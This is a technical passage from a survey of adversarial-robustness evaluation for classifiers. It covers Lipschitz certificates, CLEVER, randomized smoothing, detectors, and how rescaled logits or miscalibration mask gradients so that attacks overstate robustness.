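In the worked example, the logits are 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 0, so only the first changes with the input, by at most 5 per unit of distance. At (1, 0.5) the logit margin is 5, so the certified radius is 5 / (√2 · 5) ≈ 0.71, while the true distance to the boundary is 1. The certified radius is smaller because the factor √2 allows for two logits changing in opposite directions, and here one is constant. Bounding the margin's rate of change directly gives 5/5 = 1, which matches the distance formula for linear classifiers.

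The version with √2 also depends on how the logits are written. Subtracting 1.5x₁ + 2x₂ from both logits leaves every probability and decision unchanged but lowers L from 5 to 3.54 and raises the certified radius from 0.71 to 1. With more than two classes, an evaluator can bound each gap separately and keep the smallest radius. In the three-class example this gives 0.5, the true distance, while the bound on the whole logit vector gives 0.36.

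The same argument works for softmax probabilities, but it certifies a smaller radius. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, show that the Lipschitz constant of the softmax is 1/2, correcting a value of 1 in earlier literature. In the worked example, the probabilities therefore change by at most 2.5 per unit of distance. The gap between them is 0.987, so the certified radius is only 0.987 / (√2 · 2.5) = 0.28. The radius is small because the probability gap barely grows at high confidence, while the Lipschitz constant is set by the steepest part of the softmax.

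### Why global constants are loose

The usual way to bound L for a deep network is to multiply the constants of its layers. A linear layer's constant is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and a ReLU's is 1. Luo and colleagues prove that the whole network's constant is at most the product of these numbers.

Taking the product treats every layer as if it stretched most in the direction in which the previous one did. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite. Together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4. For ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1 and the product is about a million.

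Even an exact global constant can be too large for most inputs, because it is the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. In the ReLU example, the gap 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 20·max(0, x₁ − 1.1) has a slope of 5 where x₁ is below 1.1 and 17.5 beyond it. At (1, 0.5), the certified radius is 5/17.5 = 0.29, while the true distance to the boundary is 0.40. At (−3, 3.5), the gap is also 5 and the boundary is 1 away, but the certified radius is still 0.29 because the global constant comes from the steep region, more than four units away.

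A local constant K bounds the slope of the confidence gap m only within a distance R of the input, so it certifies a radius of min(m/K, R). Within a distance of 1 from (−3, 3.5), the slope is 5 everywhere, so the certified radius rises to 1, the true distance to the decision boundary. For a deep network, finding a valid local constant requires bounding the slope in every linear region within R of the input.

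### Networks with a controlled constant

Designers can avoid this problem by building a bound on the Lipschitz constant into the network. An orthogonal weight matrix W (WᵀW = I) preserves the distance between any two inputs, and a ReLU never increases it. A network made only of these layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, however deep it is. A logit margin of 5 then guarantees a radius of 5/√2 ≈ 3.5, and logit margins from different networks of this kind become comparable.

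Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep weights orthogonal during training. The Cayley transform takes any matrix B with Bᵀ = −B and computes (I + B/2)(I − B/2)⁻¹. If the rows of B are (0, −1) and (1, 0), the result has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is a rotation. Björck orthogonalization repeatedly corrects a matrix until it approaches an orthogonal one. After a finite number of corrections, the Lipschitz constant is approximately 1, so an evaluator should compute it from the final weights.

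These constraints reduce clean accuracy, and the guaranteed radii are still small. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, tested two such approaches on CIFAR-10. SortNet has a constant of 1 by design, and CRM enlarges margins during training while penalising a large constant. The paper reports how many clean images had a certified ℓ2 radius below each budget, and the remaining images are the certified ones:

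| ℓ2 radius | Clean images certified, SortNet | Clean images certified, CRM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 78.0% | 74.8% |
| 0.3 | 41.0% | 32.0% |
| 0.5 | 14.0% | 4.0% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% |

Certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified, cannot exceed these figures, because a certified decision may still be wrong. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 also guarantees little under the ℓ∞ norm. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR image by just 2.3/255 each produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 0.5, and the usual ℓ∞ budget is much larger, at 8/255 per value.

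### CLEVER

CLEVER (Cross-Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) estimates the local constant of an ordinary network from samples. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, summarise and extend the method. For an input x of class i and another class j, it works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random points within a distance R of x.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the gap fᵢ − fⱼ and its dual norm. Keep the largest value in the batch.
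3. Repeat this for many batches.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which describes the maxima of a quantity with a finite upper limit, to the batch maxima. The fitted upper limit is the estimate of K.
5. The score is min(gap at x / K, R). For robustness against every class, take the smallest score over j.

The fit is necessary because the largest sampled gradient is usually smaller than the true maximum. In a CIFAR experiment, Weng and colleagues used 100 batches of 200 points, or 20,000 gradients for each image and target class. On ImageNet, they used about 205,000.

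They also derived a version for networks with smooth activation functions. It uses the slope b at the input and the largest curvature a within R:

radius = [−b + √(b² + 2am)] / a.

For the circular boundary used earlier, with g = 4 − x₁² − x₂² and the input (1, 0), m = 3, b = 2 and a = 2. The formula gives (−2 + 4)/2 = 1, which is the true distance. The original version with R = 1 divides m by the slope of 4 at (2, 0), which gives 3/4. On a small CIFAR network, with the constants for both versions estimated by sampling, the new version gave a higher score for 82 per cent of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24 per cent when the target was random.

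### Goodfellow's objection

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018), Goodfellow objects that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it. If the sampled gradients do not include the steepest slope, the score can exceed the true distance to the decision boundary.

His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an undefended network, rounding every pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. The network works almost as before. But the staircase is flat except at its steps, so random sampling finds only zero gradients. CLEVER therefore estimates a slope of zero and gives a fragile network a high robustness score.

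A staircase function has jumps, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant and the theory behind CLEVER does not cover it. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a narrow ramp, which makes the function Lipschitz continuous. The designer can make the ramps so narrow that sampling is unlikely to hit one. If the ramps take up a billionth of each step, 20,000 samples of a CIFAR image, with 3,072 numbers each, would all miss the ramps about 94 per cent of the time.

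He adds that numerical rounding can turn small gradients into zeros, for example when a sigmoid unit saturates. CLEVER gives no warning when this happens, so a high score may mean either a robust network or a failed measurement.

Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids the flat parts of the softmax, and that sampling many points helps it escape small regions with misleading gradients. For the staircase, they propose Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which still passes the input through the staircase but calculates the gradient as if that layer left its input unchanged.

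They tested this on a 121-layer DenseNet with 100 ImageNet images. Without a defence, the mean score for the runner-up class was 0.142. It fell to 0.102 when each colour value was reduced from 8 to 3 bits and to 0.115 with JPEG compression, so neither defence inflated the score. The mean distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack was 0.206.

The reply shows that an evaluator who knows about a non-differentiable layer can stop it from inflating the score, but this does not make the score a lower bound on the input margin. With BPDA, the gradients describe the network without the extra layer, and the defended network can be more fragile. For example, reducing pixel values from 8 bits to 3 maps 31 to 0 and leaves 32 unchanged, so a change of 1/255 in such a pixel becomes 32/255 in the network's input. A mean score below the attack's mean distance does not prove that the score is a lower bound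 either, because the attack's distance is only an upper bound on the margin.

CLEVER can also fail when every gradient is correct. Suppose the ReLU example has 3,070 extra coordinates that do not affect the logits, and R is 1. With only the original two coordinates, 44 per cent of points drawn uniformly within R would fall in the steep region, where x₁ is above 1.1. With all 3,072, the bound by Sutton and colleagues for random noise puts the share at about 1 in 10 million. A sample of 20,000 points would almost certainly miss the steep region, and CLEVER would then estimate a slope of 5 and return a score of 1, although the true distance is 0.40. Fitting a distribution cannot correct this, because every batch has the same maximum.

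CLEVER is useful only as an estimate. If an attack finds an adversarial perturbation smaller than the score, the score is wrong, so an evaluator should always run an attack alongside CLEVER.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a guarantee by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, runs the original classifier, called the base classifier, on many noisy copies, and returns the class with the most votes. The relevant confidence is the share of votes. If the leading class gets a share pA and the runner-up pB, the smoothed decision cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

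radius = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this in 2019. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

For the two-class linear example, the formula gives the exact distance. Noise changes the decision only if its component towards the boundary is longer than 1. With σ = 0.5, a distance of 1 is two standard deviations, so class 1 gets Φ(2), or 97.7 per cent, of the votes. The radius is then 0.25 × (2 + 2) = 1. No classifier with the same vote shares can lose its lead over a shorter distance than one with a flat boundary, so the formula gives a guaranteed radius for any base classifier.

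An evaluator never knows pA exactly and has to use a lower confidence limit based on the votes, with 1 minus that limit for pB. If 900 of 1,000 votes go to the leading class, the limit at 99.9 per cent confidence is about 0.867, and the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.56. Even a unanimous vote has a limit below 1. For n votes it is 0.001^(1/n), which caps the radius:

| Number of votes, all for one class | Lower limit for pA | Largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 |
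|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

Increasing the number of votes from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the cap on the guaranteed radius by only about half. The cap also grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise makes the base classifier's votes less reliable. Each certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

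The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. Suppose the base classifier predicts class 1 everywhere except in a thin slab between 0.05 and 0.06 away from the input. With σ = 0.5, less than 1 per cent of the noisy copies land in the slab, so the smoothed classifier has a guaranteed radius of 1.2, even though the base classifier's input margin is only 0.05.

Results from Zhang and colleagues show the same difference on CIFAR-10. They smoothed a VGG16 network with σ = 0.25 and 512 votes, and rejected any input with a certified radius below the budget:

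| ℓ2 budget | Clean images certified, ordinary training | Clean images certified, training on noisy images | Successful attacks on the ordinary base network that the rule rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 54.0% | 83.0% | 38.5% |
| 0.1 | 39.8% | 78.6% | 53.0% |
| 0.3 | 4.0% | 56.2% | 95.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 35.0% | 100% |

Every successful attack produces an image that is within the budget of a clean image but that the base network classifies differently. If the certificate covered the base network, no attacked image could have a certified radius as large as the budget, and the last column would be 100 per cent in every row. The table also shows why smoothing needs a base network trained on noisy images.

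These settings use so few votes and so little noise that the largest possible radius at 99.9 per cent confidence is 0.55. Smoothing would therefore reject every image at a budget of 1.0, whichever network it used, and Zhang and colleagues report that it did so for every clean ImageNet image.

### GREAT Score

In *GREAT Score*, Li, Chen and Ho use a related bound to rate a whole classifier. They generate synthetic images with a generative model and average

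√(π/2) · max(0, p_y − max over k ≠ y of pₖ)

over them, where y is the class that each image should have. This takes one forward pass per image and no attack. They present the average as a certified level of perturbation for the images that the generator can produce.

The factor √(π/2) comes from smoothing. If a quantity always lies between −1 and 1, its average over Gaussian noise with σ = 1 changes by at most √(2/π) ≈ 0.80 per unit of distance. Dividing the smoothed classifier's probability gap by 0.80 gives a valid radius for that classifier. But on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, noise of that size would obscure most images, and the smoothed gap would usually be small.

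GREAT Score uses the probability gap without noise, and nothing limits how fast that gap can change with the input. In the toy problem from Fawzi and colleagues, every image lies 0.1 from the boundary, and rescaling the logits gives each a confidence of 0.993. The formula then gives 1.24 for every image, more than twelve times the true distance. Without a limit on how fast the gap changes, the score is not a lower bound for the deployed classifier, for a single input or on average. It also cannot exceed √(π/2) ≈ 1.25, however robust the classifier is.

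### Rejecting inputs near the boundary

A system that can refuse to answer may use a certificate to detect attacks. Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that a small perturbation cannot take an input from deep inside one class to deep inside another. If x is the clean input, x̂ the adversarial one and m the logit margin of the predicted class, then

m(x) + m(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

Moving from x to x̂ changes the gap between the logits of the original and new classes by at least m(x) + m(x̂). That gap can change by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, so the sum of the two margins can't exceed this limit. In the worked example, an attack with a budget of 1.2 can end 0.2 beyond the boundary, with a logit margin of 1. The two margins then add up to 6, which is below the limit of 8.5.

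The detector has access only to the input it receives, so its threshold has to allow for m(x) being zero. It rejects every input with a logit margin below √2 · L · ε. If L is a valid global constant, the detector rejects every successful attack within the budget. It also rejects some clean inputs, and its usefulness depends on how many.

This rule rejects exactly the inputs whose certified radius is below ε, so it should perform the same as the certified-radius rule. But Zhang and colleagues report that at a budget of 0.3 on SortNet, their rule rejected 31.5 per cent of clean images and the certified-radius rule rejected 59.0 per cent. The two calculations must have used different constants or settings. One possible reason is that SortNet is designed for the ℓ∞ norm, where each logit can change by as much as the size of the perturbation, and the gap between two logits by twice that. Using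 a factor of 2 for one rule and √2 for the other would roughly reproduce the published figures, but the rule with √2 would then have no valid guarantee. The paper's discussion also gives its certified detector a false positive rate of 35–41 per cent at a budget of 0.5, but its results table gives 58.5 per cent. The lower figures belong to detectors that estimate L.

For ordinary networks, one of these detectors runs a ten-step attack from the received input z and reaches a point z′ within the budget. With both margins measured from the class predicted at z, it calculates

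L′ = [m(z) − m(z′)] / (√2 · ε)

and rejects z if m(z) + m(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into m(z) − m(z′), so the condition becomes m(z′) ≤ 0. The estimated constant cancels out, and the detector rejects an input exactly when the ten-step attack changes its decision or produces a tie. A second version adds a nearby point with a high margin, but it also rejects every input on which the attack succeeds.

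This explains the results on CIFAR-10. With a standard VGG16, the detector rejected every adversarial example at all four budgets. It also rejected 29.5 per cent of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 92.7 per cent at 0.5, because most clean images in an ordinary network are close to the boundary too. After adversarial training, the rejection rate for clean images at 0.5 fell to 29.8 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues describe 76.4 per cent of the successful attacks at a budget of 0.1 as both rejected and formally certified. An evaluator can check this condition only with the original clean input, which a deployed system does not have. The certificate therefore confirms individual rejections after the fact but does not guarantee that the detector will reject the next attack.

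They also tested an attack that maximises the wrong class's logit margin. On CIFAR-10 the detector still rejected every successful attack, but the certified share at 0.1 fell to 9.0 per cent. Using the largest of several estimates of L raised that share to 98.0 per cent. On ImageNet, up to 2.8 per cent of attempts both fooled the classifier and escaped detection. A stronger test would search for misclassified images on which the detector's own ten-step attack fails.

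### Prototype classifiers

A nearest-prototype classifier stores one or more examples of each class and assigns an input to the class of the closest one. Moving the input by a distance t changes its distance to any prototype by at most t. If the nearest prototype of the correct class is 2 away and the nearest prototype of another class is 5 away, the decision cannot change while the input moves less than (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5.

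Raw pixel distances separate photographs poorly, so many systems first use a deep network to turn each image into a short list of features. The guarantee then applies to changes in the features. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) shows how to convert it into a guarantee for the image. If the network stretches distances by a factor of at most L, a radius of r among the features gives a radius of r/L around the image. Reducing L also brings the prototypes closer together, so it does not automatically give a larger radius.

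To keep L small, Khan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to each training image and penalise the network if the features move by more than L times the length of the noise, with L set to 0.032. At the end of training, 25 per cent of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95 per cent on CIFAR-10 still exceeded this limit. On average, the features moved by 0.028 times the length of the noise on MNIST and 0.081 times on CIFAR-10. The researchers therefore call the network's robustness empirical rather than certified.

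The gap between the target and the true constant is probably much larger than these averages indicate, because random noise rarely points in the direction of greatest stretch. The CIFAR-10 network turns 3,072 numbers into 64 features. If it is roughly linear over the sampled distances, its greatest stretch is at least √(3072/64) = 6.9 times the average, or about 0.56. A radius calculated with L = 0.032 would then be at least 17 times too large. Even if every sampled pair met the limit, the network could stretch some directions by several times that limit.

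On MNIST, the method clearly helped against the attacks tested. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, the prototype classifier with Lipschitz training kept 52.9 per cent accuracy under 40-step PGD, while accuracy was close to zero for every network without Lipschitz training. The mean ℓ2 distance found by Carlini and Wagner's attack rose from 1.57 to 2.93. On CIFAR-10, that distance was 0.194 both with and without Lipschitz training. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, it rose from 0.387 to 0.414, an increase within one standard deviation.

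With a penalty ten times as large for breaking the limit, clean accuracy fell from 75.5 to 67.0 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 66.5 to 30.7 per cent on Imagenette. Even then, 40 per cent of the CIFAR-10 pairs broke the limit.

PGD used only one random start, and the study did not include AutoAttack, so stronger attacks could lower the MNIST figure. Khan and colleagues also describe a mistake in their early experiments that made the networks look much more robust than they were. They had included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss the attack was meant to increase, although the penalty plays no part in the classifier's decision.

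## How rescaled confidence hides vulnerability

The certificates in the previous section divide a logit margin by a slope, so the scale of the logits cancels, but that scale still affects the cross-entropy loss that many attacks use. Multiplying all the logits by a constant can therefore stop such an attack without moving the decision boundary. This is a form of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients do not lead an attack to adversarial examples that exist.

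### A gradient that rounds to zero

The worked example has the logits 3x₁ + 4x₂ and 0 and the input (1, 0.5). Multiplying both logits by 10 has these effects:

1. The first logit becomes 30x₁ + 40x₂, and the logit margin rises from 5 to 50.
2. The probability of class 2 falls to exp(−50), or about 2 × 10⁻²². The probability of class 1 is 1 minus this number. In 32-bit arithmetic, the closest number below 1 is about 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁸, so the probability rounds to exactly 1.
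3. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the input is (p₁ − 1)∇f₁ + p₂∇f₂. The first term is zero because p₁ − 1 is zero, and the second is zero because f₂ is constant.
4. PGD moves each coordinate according to the sign of its gradient. The sign of zero is zero, so the attack stays at (1, 0.5) however many steps it takes.

The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is still 50/50 = 1. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.8, PGD changed the decision in three steps using the original logits, but an evaluator using the larger logits would count the same input as robust. A random start helps only if it lands where the original logit margin is below about 1.7, because the rescaled probability differs from 1 there. At this budget, about 8 per cent of random starts do.

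If the second logit also varied with the input, the gradient would not be exactly zero, because 32-bit arithmetic can store 2 × 10⁻²². PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it would still change the input. But the gradient would lack the term for the true class, so the attack would raise the other class's logit even where the true class's logit rose faster. Above a margin of about 87, the wrong class's probability drops below 10⁻³⁸, the smallest size that 32-bit numbers can store at full precision, and the computer may round it to zero as well.

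### Saturation without a defence

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in undefended networks that classify whether a bubble on a scanned ballot has been filled in. A ResNet-20's gradient was zero for one marked bubble, with logits of 49.2 and −48.6, but nonzero for a similar-looking mark, with logits of 18.5 and −18.1.

The researchers then compared APGD on the cross-entropy loss with APGD on the logit margin. These are the ResNet-20's accuracies under attack for 1,000 images that it originally classified correctly:

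| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Logit margin | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks only | Logit margin | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

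At 255/255 the attacker can replace the whole image, so 100 per cent accuracy is absurd. But the network trained on clear marks also kept all its accuracy at 8/255 under the margin attack, even though PGD's first gradient was zero for every clear mark and empty bubble tested. A zero gradient means that the measurement has failed, but it doesn't show that the network is fragile.

### Defensive distillation and logit penalties

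Defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2015, saturates the softmax as a side effect of training. The developer trains a first network with its logits divided by a high temperature, such as 20 or 100, then trains a second network to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature. The developer then deploys the second network at a temperature of 1. Its logits grew large enough in training to give confident answers after the division, so without the division they push the softmax outputs very close to 0 or 1.

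Carlini and Wagner defeated the defence by attacking the logits directly. The section on confidence scores describes the same failure in the CIFAR-10 results of Yu, Qin and colleagues.

In 2018, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed two penalties on logits. Logit pairing penalises a network for giving different logits to two images, such as a clean image and its attacked version. Logit squeezing penalises large logits. Later that year, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye attacked an ImageNet network trained with logit pairing and reduced its accuracy to 0.6 per cent. Mosbach and colleagues found that such penalties can make the loss harder for gradient attacks to maximise without making the network robust.

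Small logits do not make the gradient round to zero, but they can still weaken an attack by changing its direction. For true class y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the sum of pᵢ∇(fᵢ − f_y) over the wrong classes, so each wrong class pulls the attack in proportion to its probability. With logits of (5, 3, 1, 0) and the first class correct, the scale changes both the shares and the total:

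| Logits | Share of the runner-up | Share of the third class | Share of the fourth class | Total probability of wrong classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by 100 | 34% | 33% | 33% | 0.74 |
| Unchanged | 84% | 11% | 4% | 0.14 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

An attack on the cross-entropy loss works best at an intermediate scale. At a small scale, it pushes the input toward all the wrong classes at once. At a large scale, it concentrates on the runner-up, but rounding removes part or all of the gradient.

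The right correction can be to enlarge the logits or to shrink them. GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training that gives some images more weight than others, looked robust to PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) bypassed this robustness by multiplying the logits by a constant while searching for perturbations. The paper cites a rescaling experiment by Croce and Hein in support, but they divided the logits of a CIFAR-10 network, by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the division, almost every coordinate of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective.

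PGD run at several logit scales can still be weaker than AutoAttack. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) ran PGD with the logits multiplied by factors from 0.1 to 100. The accuracy of GAIRAT and a similar method tended to fall as the factor rose, but the paper's own network was more accurate under these attacks than under AutoAttack.

### Text classifiers with extreme confidence

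Attacks on text replace or misspell words, and many choose which words to change by how much each one affects the classifier's confidence. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that extreme confidence disrupts this search too. Their main experiments used DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

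They produced extremely high or low confidence in two ways. The first was to divide the logits of an ordinary trained model by a temperature. A very small temperature raised the model's mean confidence from 97.1 to 99.98 per cent, and a very large one lowered it to 50.00007 per cent. Neither changed the model's decision on any possible text.

The second way was accidental. They had adapted an adversarial training method called DDi-AT from image classification and noticed that its confidence was almost always near 100 per cent. They traced this to gradient normalisation, which rescales every training gradient to the same length. Without it, the mean confidence of DDi-AT was 97.0 per cent. Adding gradient normalisation to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised confidence to 99.96 per cent.

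Raina and colleagues tried two corrections. Ordinary calibration chooses the temperature that gives the correct labels of a validation set the highest likelihood. The alternative is to choose the temperature at which an attack on the validation set succeeds most often. In both cases they attacked a copy of the model with the new temperature and then tested the resulting texts on the original model. These are the accuracies under DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words:

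| Model | Mean confidence on clean texts | No correction | Ordinary calibration | Optimised temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 20.1% | 20.1% | – |
| Same model, overconfident | 99.98% | 65.6% | 21.6% | 21.1% |
| Same model, underconfident | 50.00007% | 32.2% | 31.5% | 22.0% |
| Training with gradient normalisation | 99.96% | 59.1% | 21.1% | – |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 66.7% | 22.9% | 22.3% |

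The overconfident copy makes the same decisions as the original but appears more than three times as robust. DDi-AT appears the most robust, but after calibration it leads ordinary training by less than 3 points.

The researchers used DeepWordBug to optimise the temperature, so another attack gives a more independent test. Under PWWS, which replaces whole words, the original model's accuracy was 20.4 per cent. The underconfident model's was 25.2 per cent without correction, 27.6 per cent after ordinary calibration and 20.9 per cent at the optimised temperature. The illusion was larger for the underconfident model on a data set of news articles with four topics, where its accuracy under DeepWordBug was 75.7 per cent, compared with 46.2 per cent for the original and 88.2 per cent for the overconfident copy.

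To see how the search failed, Raina and colleagues ranked the words of each review twice, by their influence on the original model and on the overconfident one. The average correlation between the two rankings was only 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, another word-replacement attack. In exact arithmetic, rescaling by a temperature could not change the ranking in a two-class problem, because the probability always rises with the logit margin. Rounding is the likely cause of the mismatch, because it makes many words appear to have the same influence or none.

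The same applies to low confidence. If the model uses 32-bit numbers, only about 12 distinct values lie between 50 and 50.00007 per cent confidence, so an attack that compares the effects of 20 words has to sort them into about a dozen levels.

### Why calibration missed the underconfident model

Ordinary calibration left the underconfident model's mean confidence at 50.00004 per cent, so it hardly changed the scale of the logits. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature was harder to find because it had to lie between 0 and 1, whereas an overconfident model can use any value above 1.

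The flatness of the likelihood is probably more important. When every confidence is within a millionth of 0.5, a small change in temperature has almost no effect on the likelihood. The search used gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. Starting from a temperature of 1, that many steps would lower it by less than 0.1, but restoring the original confidence requires a temperature of about a millionth. The likelihood is more informative for an overconfident model, because confident mistakes lower it sharply and raising the temperature immediately reduces that penalty.

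The optimised temperature avoids this problem because its search does not need the gradient of the likelihood. Accuracy under attack is high at very low and very high temperatures and lower in between, so a one-dimensional search can narrow down the minimum by comparing attacks at different temperatures. This takes much longer than calibration, which needs only the model's outputs on clean texts.

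Reusing attacks on a different model is not an adequate substitute for calibrating a model and attacking it directly. DeepWordBug texts generated against the ordinary model lowered DDi-AT's accuracy from 66.7 to 48.5 per cent, but attacking DDi-AT itself after calibration lowered it to 22.9 per cent.

### Attacking the logit margin

For image classifiers, an evaluator can avoid most of these problems by using the margin loss, which leaves out the softmax. This loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the decision is wrong. In the rescaled example, its gradient is (−30, −40). PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it reaches an error in the same three steps as it did with the original logits.

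The margin also points the attack at the right goal. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example in which maximising cross-entropy misses an adversarial example even without rounding. With ten classes, suppose an attack can reach two points:

- At point A, the true class has a probability of 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. The decision is still correct, and the loss is 2.21.
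- At point B, the true class has 0.49 and one wrong class has 0.51. The decision is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy prefers A and reports no error. An attack on the margin prefers B.

The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, and Croce and Hein point out that extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Carlini and Wagner's penalty method uses a constant c to balance the logit gap against the size of the perturbation, and the suitable value of c also depends on the scale. In the circle example, multiplying the logits by 10 would lower the threshold for c from 0.5 to 0.05, so the search over c has to cover a wide enough range.

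### The difference-of-logits-ratio loss

Croce and Hein removed the dependence on scale by dividing the margin by another difference between logits. If z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, … are the logits in descending order and y is the true class, the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

For logits of (5, 3, 1, 0) with the first class correct, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 10 gives −(50 − 30)/(50 − 10), which is also −0.5. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and positive for a misclassified one.

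AutoAttack uses a version that aims at a chosen class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2).

The different denominator is necessary when the target is the third-ranked class. With the original denominator, the loss for that class would be −(5 − 1)/(5 − 1) = −1 at every correctly classified point where the target stayed third, so the gradient would be zero. The new denominator gives −4/4.5 = −0.89, which can vary as the input changes.

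DLR needs at least three classes, and its targeted version needs at least four. The ballot networks have two, so the researchers kept only DLR's numerator, the margin loss. In Croce and Hein's comparison on networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, accuracy under attack was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower. The margin loss is therefore usually good enough, but it can overstate robustness by more than DLR does.

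A DLR value does not measure distance. For logits of (5, 4.9, 4.9, 0), the loss is −0.1/0.1 = −1, its lowest possible value, although the true class leads by only 0.1.

Losses of this kind are unsuitable for scoring whole classifiers. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove that under cross-entropy, the margin loss or DLR, a classifier with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower worst-case loss than a perfectly robust one. For example, a two-class model that is right everywhere by a logit margin of 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 0.688. A model that is wrong by a margin of 0.001 on 99 per cent of inputs and right with near certainty on the rest has a lower average cross-entropy, 0.687. An evaluator should use the loss to search for errors and then count them.

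### Rescaling at every step

Another remedy keeps the cross-entropy loss but rescales the logits before computing each gradient. The MIFPE loss divides the logits by the current gap between the top two, treating that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. The gap that enters the softmax is then always 1, so the confidence in the worked example is 0.73 whether the original margin was 5 or 50.

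Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, replace the gap of 1 with a gap t that minimises a bound on the relative rounding error. With two classes, this means maximising t/(1 + exp(t)). The maximum, at t = 1.28, is only 4 per cent above the value at t = 1. With ten classes and equal wrong logits, the best t is 2.1 and the gain is 43 per cent. They report that the new loss outperforms cross-entropy, the margin loss, DLR and MIFPE on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Their theory suggests that most of the benefit comes from correcting the scale rather than from optimising t, since a margin of 50 shrinks the gradient by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

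*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) replaces the last layer's logits with the angles between the features and each class's weights. Model accuracy under this attack stayed stable when the researchers scaled the logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, while accuracy under ordinary PGD changed noticeably.

### Recent defences

New defences still show large gaps in accuracy between attacks on different losses. *Neural Uncertainty Principle* (2026) describes a method that masks parts of the input during training. The method strongly resisted standard gradient attacks but had almost no accuracy under APGD on the DLR loss. Adding penalties on logit variance and inconsistent outputs improved accuracy under DLR attacks but reduced it under cross-entropy attacks. Since a variance penalty resembles logit squeezing, the improved version also needs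 testing with gradient-free attacks.

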